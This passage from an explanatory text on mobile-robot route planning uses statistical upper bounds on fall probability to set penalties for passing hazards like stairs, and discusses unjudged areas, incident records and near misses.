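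Near misses and accidents could reveal mistakes in human judgement, but recordings contain few of these events, as HALO found. A place may also have no recorded accidents because the robot has rarely driven there.

A confidence bound takes this into account. After n independent trips past a place without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a fall per trip is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

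If we again assume a fall is as bad as 1,000 m of driving, a cautious planner can multiply this bound by 1,000 to get a penalty for passing the stairs.

| Trips without a fall | Upper bound per trip | Penalty for passing the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 m |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 m |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 m |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 m |

The 14 m detour is 4 m longer than the direct route, so the planner would avoid the stairs until the robot had completed about 750 safe trips past them. But a robot that always takes the detour would never make those trips. Someone would have to drive it past the stairs under supervision, inspect the place or provide other evidence. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so safe trips on a dry floor are weak evidence that a wet floor is safe.

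The planner could apply the same caution to places that nobody has judged, giving them a default penalty and lowering it as evidence accumulates. But if every unjudged cell had the same high penalty, the planner could no longer distinguish a stairwell from an ordinary office that nobody had judged. Engineers could reduce this problem by first asking people about the unjudged places that the robot's most common routes would cross.

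Incident records could provide another check on people's answers. A stretch with a low penalty but many emergency stops, skids or human interventions per trip would need another inspection. The number of trips matters because five skids in 50 trips are more worrying than five in 5,000. None of the studies in this section made this comparison.

Near misses would reveal some dangers sooner than falls. If the robot falls on average once in 1,000 trips, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 trips will pass without a fall. If near misses are ten times as common, at least one would almost certainly occur in those trips. But a robot that cannot detect the top of a staircase cannot record how close it came, so someone would have to measure where the edge is and compare that with the robot's recorded path.
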